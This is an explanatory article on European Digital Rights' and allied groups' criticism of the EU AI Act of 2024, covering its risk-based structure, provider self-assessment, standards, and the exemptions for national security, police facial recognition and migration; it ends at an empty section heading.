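# Jan Penfrat and European Digital Rights on the EU AI Act of 2024

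## Who is Jan Penfrat, and what was EDRi's verdict on the final AI Act?

Jan Penfrat is a senior policy advisor at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. Penfrat works mostly on other EU technology laws, and colleagues spoke for EDRi on the AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. EDRi coordinated a coalition of digital, human rights and social justice groups that campaigned on the Act while the EU negotiated it. In 2024 the coalition judged that the final text protected people too weakly, above all from police, border and security agencies, but counted several provisions as its own successes.

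### Penfrat, EDRi and the coalition

According to EDRi's announcement of the appointment, Penfrat began as a policy consultant at the lobbying firm EUTOP, then covered internet regulation, IT security and open source software as a freelance reporter for the German magazine Golem.de. Penfrat also has master's degrees from the College of Europe and Freiburg University, and co-founded the Privacy Training Center, a Belgian non-profit. The EDRi job covered platform regulation, access to electronic evidence, online disinformation, surveillance and telecommunications.

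AI was not on that list, and later descriptions of the job do not add it. In November 2026 BeLibre (2026), a Belgian group concerned with privacy, security and digital sovereignty, welcomed Penfrat to its board and listed Penfrat's areas of work at EDRi as platform regulation, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DSA sets duties for online platforms, such as how they handle illegal content, and the DMA restrains the market power of the largest ones. The articles listed on EDRi's *jan penfrat* page fit this description, and none concerns the AI Act. They include a complaint against Meta under the DSA, an essay on how technology companies resist the DSA and DMA, and criticism of EU plans for medical records.

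re:publica's conference biography, *Jan Penfrat*, describes EDRi as an association of civil society organisations from across Europe. Its members include Access Now, Amnesty International and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper against the 2026 law that amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk rules. The coalition on AI also included groups outside EDRi's membership, such as the European Disability Forum.

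Two of Penfrat's colleagues were EDRi's public voices on AI. Sarah Chander, then a senior policy adviser, spoke for it in Context's *What does the AI Act mean for digital rights in the EU*, after Parliament agreed its own tougher draft in 2023. Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, gave its view of the finished law in April 2024 in Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*. She said people had been promised a law centred on them and had got one "with very little to protect us".

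None of the 2024 verdicts described below carries Penfrat's name. The coalition wrote the long assessment of April 2024, with Jakubowska contributing for EDRi. EDRi issued the statement of 1 August 2024 as an institution and does not list it among Penfrat's articles. Penfrat comes closest to the subject in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, a report on how to enforce the Act. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed Penfrat for its chapter on lessons from the DSA, but they pooled the interviews with a survey and credited no opinion to Penfrat individually. In October 2026, Penfrat (2026) and a co-author harshly criticised the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, but that is a separate measure, and the criticism concerned Europe's approach to digital sovereignty.

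### The law in outline

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, agreed on a text in December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most duties were to begin later: the bans in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose AI models in August 2025 and most of the rest in August 2026.

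The Act follows a risk-based approach, which means that the duties grow with the danger a use of AI is thought to pose. European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) gives the tiers with examples:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans these uses. One is "social scoring" of people by governments or companies.
- High risk. Software for recruitment falls here. It must meet requirements on risk mitigation, the quality of data, information for users and human oversight.
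- Transparency risk. A chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal risk. Spam filters face no obligation, and the Commission puts most AI systems in this tier.

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have their own rules outside these tiers, with extra duties for the most capable.

Duties also differ between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Iwańska and colleagues give the example of a company that sells several municipalities a system for assessing risk in welfare claims. The company is the provider and each municipality is a deployer. A municipality that builds the system in-house has both sets of duties. This matters for the coalition's assessment because several of its gains are duties that the first draft did not place on deployers.

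### The scorecard of April 2024

EDRi first reacted in a thread of short posts on the day of Parliament's vote. It called the bans "as hole-filled as Swiss cheese", complained of double standards for police, migration and security agencies, and concluded that this was "NOT a law that puts people first". *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a more considered response from eleven contributors at nine organisations, followed on 3 April. Amnesty International has a full copy. The coalition worked from the text of 6 March, before the final corrections, so at least one article number it cites differs from the published law.

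The coalition assessed lawmakers against three demands it had made of them, asking "How did they do?" under each and answering with eleven findings in total. It gave the findings no marks or weights. Six of the eleven record some gain, and four of those six fall under the demand for accountability, transparency, accessibility and redress. Of the four findings on limiting surveillance, only one records a gain.

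On accountability, transparency, accessibility and redress, the coalition's clearest success is on disability. High-risk systems must meet accessibility requirements, as the coalition had asked, but it also wanted them for systems in the lower risk tiers.

The next gain is wider registration in a public EU database of high-risk systems. The first draft required only providers to register, and the coalition says it persuaded lawmakers to extend the duty to deployers. A provider now enters the system's purpose, the information it uses and how it works. A public authority that uses the system adds a summary of its impact assessments. Private deployers are exempt, however, so a company that screens job applicants with a high-risk system does not have to register that use. Police and migration authorities register less information, in a section closed to the public.

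Some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment describing how the system may affect people's rights. The coalition claims this as a success too, but doubts that it will prevent much harm. It found no explicit duty to decide whether the listed risks are acceptable, or to prevent them where possible. Deployers have to say what they will do once a risk materialises, by which time the harm has probably happened. Late in the process, negotiators also removed the requirement to consult outside groups and the people affected.

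The coalition had wanted a section on the "Rights of Affected Persons" and got a shorter chapter on remedies. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices compliance, and can ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The coalition also wrote in its scorecard that public interest organisations could not lodge complaints, which seems to be wrong. Four months later Karolina Iwańska of ECNL, who had also contributed to the scorecard, wrote with colleagues that anyone may report an infringement to the authority, even if they are not directly affected. They described the weakness more precisely, writing that the authority need not issue a decision on the complaint and that groups can seek collective redress only where the violation affects people as consumers. In Computer Weekly's example of the second limit, a group could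 act for people harmed by credit scoring, but not for protesters whom the police had scanned with facial recognition.

Exports are the only issue under this demand on which EDRi found no gain. EU companies may export systems that the Act bans in the EU, and high-risk systems made for export do not have to meet the EU's safeguards.

**Surveillance by police, migration and security agencies.** The coalition had asked for complete bans on several practices and got partial bans on predictive policing, live facial recognition in public places, biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by bodily features) and emotion recognition. It called these bans "an important signal that the EU is prepared to draw red lines", but feared that the exceptions would legitimise some forms of mass surveillance. It saw no gain on the national security exemption, facial recognition applied to recordings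 or the treatment of migrants.

A late change to the Act lets providers decide, within limits, that a system in a listed high-risk area is not high-risk. The coalition attributed the change to "heavy industry lobbying" but cited no evidence for this in its scorecard.

The final Act improved on the first draft, which had no environmental provisions. Providers of general-purpose models must now document their energy consumption, and the Commission must develop a method for measuring it. Standard-setters are to develop reporting procedures that should reduce the energy and other resources that high-risk systems use. The coalition called this a tentative first step because the rules largely left out water use and the mining of minerals.

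The groups behind the scorecard differed in their own statements on the Act. Access Now headed its statement "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement". The European Disability Forum spoke of a partial win. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group with two people among the contributors, used the mildest phrase. Its guide *AI act* (2022), last updated in June 2025, calls the law "a humble step forward" in protecting fundamental rights.

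### The statement of August 2024

When the Act entered into force, EDRi published a statement titled "EU takes modest step as AI law comes into effect". In the posts announcing it, EDRi asked whether the law had delivered on putting people and human rights at the centre and answered "Not really", but also mentioned "some silver linings".

ARTICLE 19, a free expression group and coalition partner, issued its own version of the statement, *EU modest step taken as AI law comes into effect* (2024). The group regretted that the law did not take a more rights-based approach, which would start from people's rights and apply safeguards wherever a system may affect them. It also listed what the groups could use: technical requirements for developers, transparency rules for public bodies, accessibility, redress, and bans on some of the most harmful systems.

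Most of the text is about what should happen next. ARTICLE 19 asked for the Act to be interpreted in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and for strong and independent supervisory authorities. It wanted new measures to fill the gaps on migration, national security, exports, accessibility and the environment. It urged member states to use the discretion the Act leaves them to ban remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. It also wanted unlawful uses stopped quickly once the bans applied, and a real role for civil society in writing standards and codes of practice. EDRi made the same five requests more briefly.

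This is gentler than the "Swiss cheese" comparison in March, probably in large part because the groups could no longer change the text and so had reason to stress the parts they could build on. Their list of gaps had hardly changed. A year later, EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* (2025) described civil society, including EDRi, as "generally lukewarm" about the final law, but credited the law with red lines and a framework of transparency.

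### What the law's supporters said

The officials who had promoted the Act claimed the opposite in almost the same words. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said that Europe's approach to technology "puts people first" and protects everyone's rights, in a press release reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, called the Act an "effective, proportionate and world-first framework for AI", according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s landmark AI Act comes into force* (2024). The Commission also argued more broadly that one set of rules for all EU countries would protect health, safety and rights and reduce the administrative burden on businesses.

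Parliament's larger groups had been just as pleased in March. Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* collected the reactions. The Socialists and Democrats promised that the law would protect people's rights however the technology developed, and the liberal Renew group said it set global norms. Breton's summary was "Democracy one, Lobby zero". This is hard to reconcile with the coalition's account of the late change on high-risk systems, or with the Left group's complaint that the law put Big Tech's interests above citizens' safety. A slogan is not evidence of who influenced the text. The Socialists and Democrats' promise can be checked more easily, and it was too broad, because people whom the police assess with a high-risk system cannot look that system up in the public database.

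Alexandra Geese, a Green member of Parliament, defended the Act more carefully. She told Computer Weekly that her side had worked for a complete ban on live biometric surveillance and that the Council had watered down the list of bans, even after the final round of negotiations. She and EDRi agree that the Act fell short of a complete ban, but she supported it because without it "we would have no instrument to hold the AI industry accountable".

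Much of the disagreement between Geese and the coalition arises because she compared the Act with having no AI law, while the coalition's scorecard measured it against a list of demands that no negotiated text was likely to meet in full. A reader can therefore accept nearly all of the coalition's findings and still think that Parliament was right to vote yes. But the coalition also argued that on some points the Act could leave people worse off than before, for example by setting a lower threshold for police use of facial recognition on recordings than EU data protection law already did. If that reading of the law is correct, the objection holds even when the Act is compared with having no AI law.

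Jakubowska wanted the Act's rules applied as strongly as possible and did not ask for its repeal, but she objected to treating it as a global blueprint for protecting rights and democracy. Breton had said on the day of the vote that Europe was now "a global standard-setter in AI". According to Iwańska and colleagues, countries elsewhere had begun to copy the Act by August 2024, "with uncertain results".

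## Why does EDRi object to the risk-based structure, self-assessment and technical standards?

EDRi and its allies object that the AI Act protects people mainly from dangers that lawmakers listed, and that it lets the companies selling the systems make the first judgement on most questions. A provider decides whether its own product is high-risk and usually whether it meets the requirements. To meet them, the provider can follow technical standards that private bodies write. The Act's articles largely support this description, but they limit providers more than the coalition's scorecard suggests.

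### Rights and risks

The fullest case for a rights-based approach comes from Access Now, an EDRi member, rather than from EDRi or Penfrat. Access Now published *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* a few months before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The group accepted that companies can sensibly assess risks to their own operations. It objected that the planned law would have them weigh those risks against other people's rights, when they had an interest in judging the danger to be small. In its view, rights are "non-negotiable" and companies must respect them at any level of risk.

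Access Now also feared that a harmful system wrongly placed in a low-risk category would escape proper oversight. For example, it thought people underestimate the harm of software that guesses gender from faces, which systematically misclassifies trans people. The group thought even a high-risk label was inadequate for the worst uses, such as remote biometric identification, because the label implies that safeguards could make them acceptable.

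It wanted anyone developing or deploying AI, in any field, to show through a human rights impact assessment that the system does not violate rights. Risk could still help decide what should follow from the assessment.

The model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data. The GDPR gives people rights over their data that apply however risky the processing is. An unsuccessful job applicant can ask the employer what personal data it holds, whatever software it used. Under the AI Act, the same applicant can demand an explanation of the decision only if the software was high-risk. Leufer and Hidvegi argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that this move away from the GDPR's approach weakens the Act's protection of human rights. Daniel Leufer works for Access Now and contributed to the coalition's scorecard.

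The contrast is real, but Access Now overstated it. The GDPR also lets a company process personal data for its own "legitimate interests" unless the person's rights outweigh them, and the company makes that judgement first. The coalition accepts, in the scorecard that Amnesty International hosts, that national security can justify exceptions if someone assesses them case by case. Since rights do get weighed against other interests, the stronger part of the argument is that a company with a product to sell is not a reliable judge of how to weigh them.

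Harm outside the listed categories escapes the Act's high-risk duties, but the GDPR and anti-discrimination law still apply, so the claim that such harm escapes the law is also too broad. Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Packed with Loopholes*, a critique from three civil society groups. They add that enforcing those laws mostly takes litigation and case-by-case assessment, which in their view has not prevented violations in the past.

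### What a provider has to do

The list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named under each area count as high-risk. The Commission can amend these uses without a full new law if certain conditions are met. AI in products such as medical devices qualifies as high-risk under separate rules.

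A provider first compares the list with its system's intended purpose, which is the use it describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. In the general part of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the rules but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

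A listed system can still avoid the high-risk label. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, contains the exception that the coalition attacked. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider has to show that the system is meant to do one of four things:

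- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files
- improve the result of finished human work, such as polishing a text someone has drafted
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person's life, such as their performance at work, health or likely behaviour.

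The Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly, but it also writes that nobody separately assesses whether an exempt system is dangerous. A system that meets one of the conditions counts as posing no significant risk, even though "certain risks might remain".

Before selling an exempt system, the provider must write down the system's purpose, why it is on the list, which condition applies and why it does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in the EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this registration duty in 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still include it.

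Unless an exception applies, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment covering all the high-risk requirements, from data quality to cybersecurity, and repeat it after any substantial change. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight areas do this assessment internally. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider needs a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, unless it has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses internal assessment. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure that already exists for them.

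| Claim | Who makes it | Outside check beforehand | Outside check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's purpose is not on the list | Provider | None | Market surveillance authority |
| A listed system qualifies for the exception | Provider | None; registration needs no approval | The authority can demand the documents, order compliance and impose penalties |
| A high-risk system meets the requirements | Provider | None in seven areas; sometimes a notified body for biometrics | Market surveillance authority |
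| A deployer has identified the risks to people's rights | Deployer | None; the deployer notifies the authority | Market surveillance authority |

The coalition called the result a "self-regulatory exercise". That is right about timing, since most of these systems can go on sale without approval from anyone outside the company. It is too strong overall, because the provider must meet one of four conditions and keep a written record, and it faces penalties if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. How well this deters providers depends on enforcement, and Day and colleagues doubt that the authorities will have the money and staff to investigate every exempt system. There is no track record yet, because the duties for listed uses now start only in December 2027.

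### The example of a recruitment tool

Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose a company sells employers a tool that converts CVs from different file formats into one and sorts them by format. The European Commission lists file conversion as an example of a preparatory task, provided the tool does not evaluate anyone. The provider can document why the tool is not high-risk, register it and sell it without a conformity assessment. Employers who buy it have no high-risk duties either.

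Now suppose the company adds a function that compares each CV with the job description and ranks the candidates. Using personal data to evaluate people's suitability for work is profiling, so the exception no longer applies. The tool would meet none of the four conditions anyway, because its ranking influences who gets an interview. This is true even if a recruiter can overrule the ranking. The provider now has to meet all the high-risk requirements, but it still assesses its own compliance because employment is one of the seven areas.

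The company could not avoid this by splitting the ranking tool into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess them together. Other cases are harder to classify. The draft guidelines exempt software that writes a job description from skills a recruiter has chosen, but not software that determines which skills the job needs. They also exempt a tool that organises incoming CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but a tool that searches CV databases by criteria the recruiter enters and returns a shortlist is high-risk. The difference between those two tools is small, and the provider is the first to decide whether its own product is high-risk.

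As Day and colleagues point out, when a provider exempts itself, the deployer's duties fall away as well. One of those duties, listed in the European Commission's account of the Act, is to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If a provider wrongly exempts a tool for ranking job candidates, the employer in practice has no such duty, and the rejected candidates, who have the most reason to complain, may never learn that the tool exists. This objection is stronger than the general complaint about self-regulation, and the public register is the only part of Article 6 that answers it.

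### Who writes the standards?

Many of the Act's requirements are general, such as the rule that a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Under Article 40, a provider that follows them benefits from a presumption of conformity, so authorities start by assuming that its system complies.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. They missed the deadline of August 2025 and were still working in September 2026. Both are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. These bodies send experts to the drafting committees, and many of the experts work for companies, which can afford to pay someone to attend years of meetings. Organisations representing consumers or workers can take part but cannot vote.

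The coalition noted in its scorecard that "even company representatives" would be setting standards, and wanted the work done in the open. Before the Act's adoption, Bram Vranken of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory had warned in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published by Social Europe, that standards bodies would give large technology companies another way to influence the Act. Vranken, who wrote mainly about lobbying over general-purpose models, reported that 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. This is evidence of industry's access to officials, but it does not show who dominates the standards committees, or that lobbying produced the exception in Article 6(3).

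The doubt about standards holds even if the people writing them act in good faith. Some of the work is ordinary engineering, such as specifying what a system should record in its logs, but some of it involves decisions about rights. A standard that allowed a recruitment tool to make somewhat more mistakes about women than about men would in effect set how much unequal treatment the law tolerates. Engineers can measure the difference in error rates, but engineering expertise does not settle what difference is acceptable.

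Standards cannot change the bans or the list of high-risk uses, and an authority can still find that a system that follows them breaks the law. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, also points out that they are voluntary, since a provider can show compliance in other ways. In practice, providers have less choice than this suggests. The Commission calls standards "decisive for legal certainty", and in biometrics they also determine whether a provider may do without an outside assessor. Once the standards exist, fewer biometric systems may need an independent check. The coalition's concern about who writes the standards therefore still applies, at least to the parts that involve value judgements.

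### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Act requires a version of the assessment that Access Now wanted, but in far fewer cases. Article 27 covers only public bodies, providers of public services, and companies that use high-risk systems to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer using the ranking tool described above does not have to write an assessment.

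Those it does cover must describe, before first use, how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if that harm occurs. They must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but do not need its approval. Access Now had asked for independent experts and regulators to make the assessment, before use and regularly during it.

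The coalition complains that deployers must list risks but need not prevent them. This is a fair reading of Article 27, but other articles do require prevention. Providers must design high-risk systems to minimise risks to fundamental rights, and deployers must act on risks they identify while using those systems.

The provider often cannot see the risks that matter most. According to the European Commission, the assessment exists because some risks become clear only when one knows where and how a deployer will use the system. A municipality might know, for example, that many of its welfare claimants have irregular incomes that the software handles badly. Article 27 requires the municipality to record this but does not expressly forbid it from using the software. Day and colleagues hoped that the AI Office's template would fix some of the shortcomings. A good template could prompt better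 answers, but it cannot add a prohibition to the article.

### Two replies from legal scholars

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, defends risk-based regulation in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that it sets clear priorities, directs scarce resources to the greatest dangers and can balance a technology's harms against its benefits. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, supported the research, although Ebers describes it as independent.

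Ebers objects that the Act counts harms but gives too little weight to benefits, and that lawmakers chose the high-risk categories with little evidence. The Commission had conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added categories with little or no explanation, and Ebers calls the outcome "largely arbitrary". The fixed list covers harmless tools, such as duplicate detectors, and leaves providers to prove that these tools deserve an exemption. It also omits some risky tools, such as care robots that talk to elderly people but do not count as medical devices.

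This supports the coalition on two points. Ebers agrees that harmful systems can fall outside the list, and concedes that a risk-based approach is "difficult to reconcile" with protecting fundamental rights. Ebers argues that an act either violates a right or does not, and that thinking about risk across a whole society can hide severe harm to one person. This concession carries some weight because it comes from a defender of risk-based regulation with industry support.

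Ebers and the coalition disagree about Article 6(3), which Ebers considers a burden on providers and the coalition considers a loophole. They also disagree about how to fix the Act. Ebers would use guidelines, amendments by the Commission and harmonised standards, but Day and colleagues think the Act already leaves too much to the Commission, secondary legislation and voluntary codes. Ebers may be right that guidelines, amendments and standards are the quickest tools available, but using them would give more decisions to the institutions whose openness the coalition doubts.

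Vera Lúcia Raposo, another legal scholar, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive. Raposo objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the same standards are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and that few notified bodies can assess products under several EU laws at once. The first objection fits with the coalition's doubts about standards, but the second matters less for the systems that worry EDRi most, because most listed high-risk uses need no notified body. Raposo's examples mainly show that the duties are unclear or overlap, rather than that they are excessive.

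Raposo is more persuasive on complexity. Complicated rules favour whoever has the most lawyers, money and time, and inconsistent application does not protect anyone's rights. This also counts against Access Now's alternative. An impact assessment for every AI system would close the gaps in the list, but it would also cover many harmless products. If independent experts and regulators had to make the assessments, they would need far more staff than the authorities Day and colleagues already expect to be overstretched.

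## What do the exemptions for national security, police and migration allow?

The AI Act does not apply to national security. It bans several police uses of AI, with exceptions, and none of its bans specifically targets migration control. EDRi and its allies see this as a separate, weaker set of rules for the authorities with the most power over people. Their criticism is fairly accurate for migration and searches of recorded footage, but on national security, other EU law limits governments more than the Act's wording suggests.

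### National security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that public agencies or private companies sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An intelligence service that runs facial recognition on a city's cameras to find a suspected spy therefore does not need authorisation under the Act, and does not have to register the system or assess its effects on people's rights.

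Governments defend the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. On this view, the EU had no power to regulate national security, and Article 2(3) of the AI Act only confirms that.

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition calls it "a blanket exemption". The coalition is a separate alliance on migration and policing, formed in February 2023, whose members include EDRi, Access Now and Statewatch. It published its statement on the Act, *A dangerous precedent*, on the day of Parliament's vote in March 2024. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, an EDRi affiliate, answers the treaty argument by saying that the treaty does not require a complete exclusion and that governments must still respect general principles of EU law such as proportionality.

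Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, makes the more detailed case in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). In its *La Quadrature du Net* ruling of 2020, the EU's Court of Justice limited the national security exception to activities the state carries out itself. EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, and Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's reading of the treaties takes precedence over the Act.

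The treaty clearly supports some exclusion, but the Court's ruling casts doubt on one this wide. However, the ruling concerned telecommunications companies that governments had required to keep or hand over customers' data. A security service that buys facial recognition software imposes no such duty on the seller, so the Court might treat the two cases differently.

Critics also fear that police will relabel ordinary work as national security. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, write that police with national security concerns could now "freely" target climate demonstrations. But the Court defines national security by threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, and distinguishes them from the general risk of disorder, even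 serious disorder, so a peaceful march falls far short. If police use the same system against ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. Data protection law still applies if the personal data came from a private company or the police.

It is unclear who would notice an abuse, because nobody has to register an exempt use. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that the exemptions would have little impact because national constitutions also protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied in effect that such protection mostly comes after the violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Ekker is probably right about what the law permits, but people who never learn they were under surveillance can hardly use their constitutional rights to challenge it.

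### Police

Article 5 bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to find or identify suspects in 16 kinds of crime, from murder to environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

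Such uses are legal only if a member state passes a law permitting them, and it can permit only some of them or none. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Police may look only for specific people.

The case for an exception is easiest to see when a child has been abducted, but a facial recognition system has to scan every passer-by to find one person. EDRi warned in 2020 that using this technology in public places "means the end of anonymity in those places". Judicial approval limits whom the police may look for, but it does not reduce the number of faces the cameras scan.

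The rules for recordings are in Article 26(10) and are much looser:

| | Live identification | Identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Permitted purposes | Certain victims and missing people, imminent threats, 16 kinds of serious crime | Any criminal offence or real threat of one, criminal proceedings, a specific missing person |
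| Approval | Court or independent authority, normally beforehand | Court or administrative authority; police can apply up to 48 hours after starting |
| Use without approval | Only while an urgent application is pending | Also for the first identification of a suspect from facts linked to the offence |
| Start date | February 2025 | December 2027 |

The Act's preamble justifies the difference on the grounds that live identification has an immediate effect and leaves limited chance to check or correct a result. Danes je nov dan calls the distinction arbitrary. This objection is persuasive for protests, since someone who fears being identified at a march has little reason to care whether it happens on the spot or a week later. But the group goes too far in suggesting that police could identify protesters from recordings without suspecting a crime, because Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches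 with no link to an offence, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a missing person.

The coalition behind the April 2024 scorecard had also claimed that the Act sets a lower threshold for searching recordings than existing data protection law. The legal threshold has not fallen, because Article 26(10) leaves the EU's directive on police data in force, and that directive allows police to process biometric data only where "strictly necessary". Police may still come to treat the Act's looser conditions as sufficient, but this is a smaller concern than the one the coalition raised.

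The ban on predictive policing covers only predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, and only if they rest solely on profiling or on personality traits. Software that rated a teenager's risk of offending from age, address and family background alone would be illegal. The ban does not apply to software that supports an officer's assessment of facts directly linked to a crime, though such software may be high-risk. Software that predicts which streets will have burglaries generally falls outside both the ban and the high-risk list because it does not assess individuals. This matters to groups concerned about discrimination because sending more patrols to a neighbourhood affects everyone who lives there.

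### Migration and borders

The high-risk list covers four kinds of migration use:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessments of the risk a traveller poses, for example of irregular migration
- help for officials examining asylum, visa or residence applications
- systems that detect or identify people, apart from checks of travel documents

Authorities may use all of these if they meet the high-risk requirements. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition wanted some uses banned outright, including discriminatory risk assessments and predictive tools that facilitate pushbacks, in which border forces turn people back without considering their claims to asylum. It also objected that the ban on emotion recognition does not apply at the border. The ban covers only workplaces and education, so border guards can still use a lie detector that an employer could not use on staff.

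The alliance's complaint about gaps in the list is only partly right. The #ProtectNotSurveil statement names biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners and forecasting tools as missing. The adopted text does list systems for identifying people, but it leaves out scanners that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be and tools that forecast the movements of groups.

Forecasting is probably the most serious omission. A government can use a prediction of where boats will arrive to prepare beds or to send patrols that turn the boats back, and the Act imposes no high-risk duties for either use. Other law makes pushbacks illegal, and the Act's preamble rules out using AI to evade the Refugee Convention, but a preamble creates no duty to assess such a tool or keep records of its use.

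The alliance's main complaint about the systems on the list is secrecy. Under Article 49(4), police, migration and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database. The Commission and certain national authorities can read it, but journalists, researchers and the people affected cannot. There is a reasonable case for keeping some details confidential, because a smuggler could learn from a description of exactly how a risk assessment works, but this doesn't justify hiding the assessment's existence from the public. The Act could have required a short public entry giving each system's name, purpose and user, and kept the technical details confidential.

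Article 111 delays the rules for the EU's own large databases on migration and security. These include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints; the Schengen Information System, used for police and border alerts; and ETIAS, which authorises visa-free travel. AI components in use before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. The bans in Article 5 already apply to these databases, so Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in European policing and border control, is inaccurate when it calls the delay "a total exemption from the law until 2030". The delay still matters in practice because most of the safeguards for tools that profile and assess travellers are in the high-risk rules, and Statewatch reports that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, is building such tools.

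### How governments obtained the exemptions

Investigate Europe analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and interviewed people who took part in the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 draft had excluded only military systems from the Act. The documents show that at a meeting on 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later backed the French position. A source in the European Parliament said their side had lost the dispute.

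Governments also resisted limits on police. Spain, which chaired the Council's negotiations in late 2023, called predictive policing an important tool, and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against banning it completely. France wanted police to be able to search for violent extremists by signs of religion or political opinion, such as a badge. The final ban on sorting people by bodily features to infer their beliefs or ethnicity has an exception for law enforcement. Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police will be free to use such systems. The wording permits that reading, but it could also mean only that police may sort images they lawfully hold.

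Greece demanded that the ban on live identification exclude prisons and border zones. The preamble now excludes prisons and border control from publicly accessible spaces, which largely meets that demand. Several governments also tried to add dozens of crimes to the list that justifies live identification, but failed.

The minutes are good evidence of what governments asked for, and many of the requests match the final text. They are weaker evidence that France caused each change, because other states often wanted the same thing. Whether governments "diluted" the law depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The Commission's draft did not ban predictive policing or emotion recognition. Parliament proposed those bans and the governments narrowed them, so on both points the Act is weaker than Parliament's version but stricter than the Commission's draft. National security is the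 clearest case of governments removing something the Commission had proposed to regulate.

Police forces also lobbied. Statewatch obtained a document crediting the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and publication duties. The group has a reason to exaggerate its influence, but the changes it mentions were made.

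### Facial recognition at banned Pride marches in Hungary

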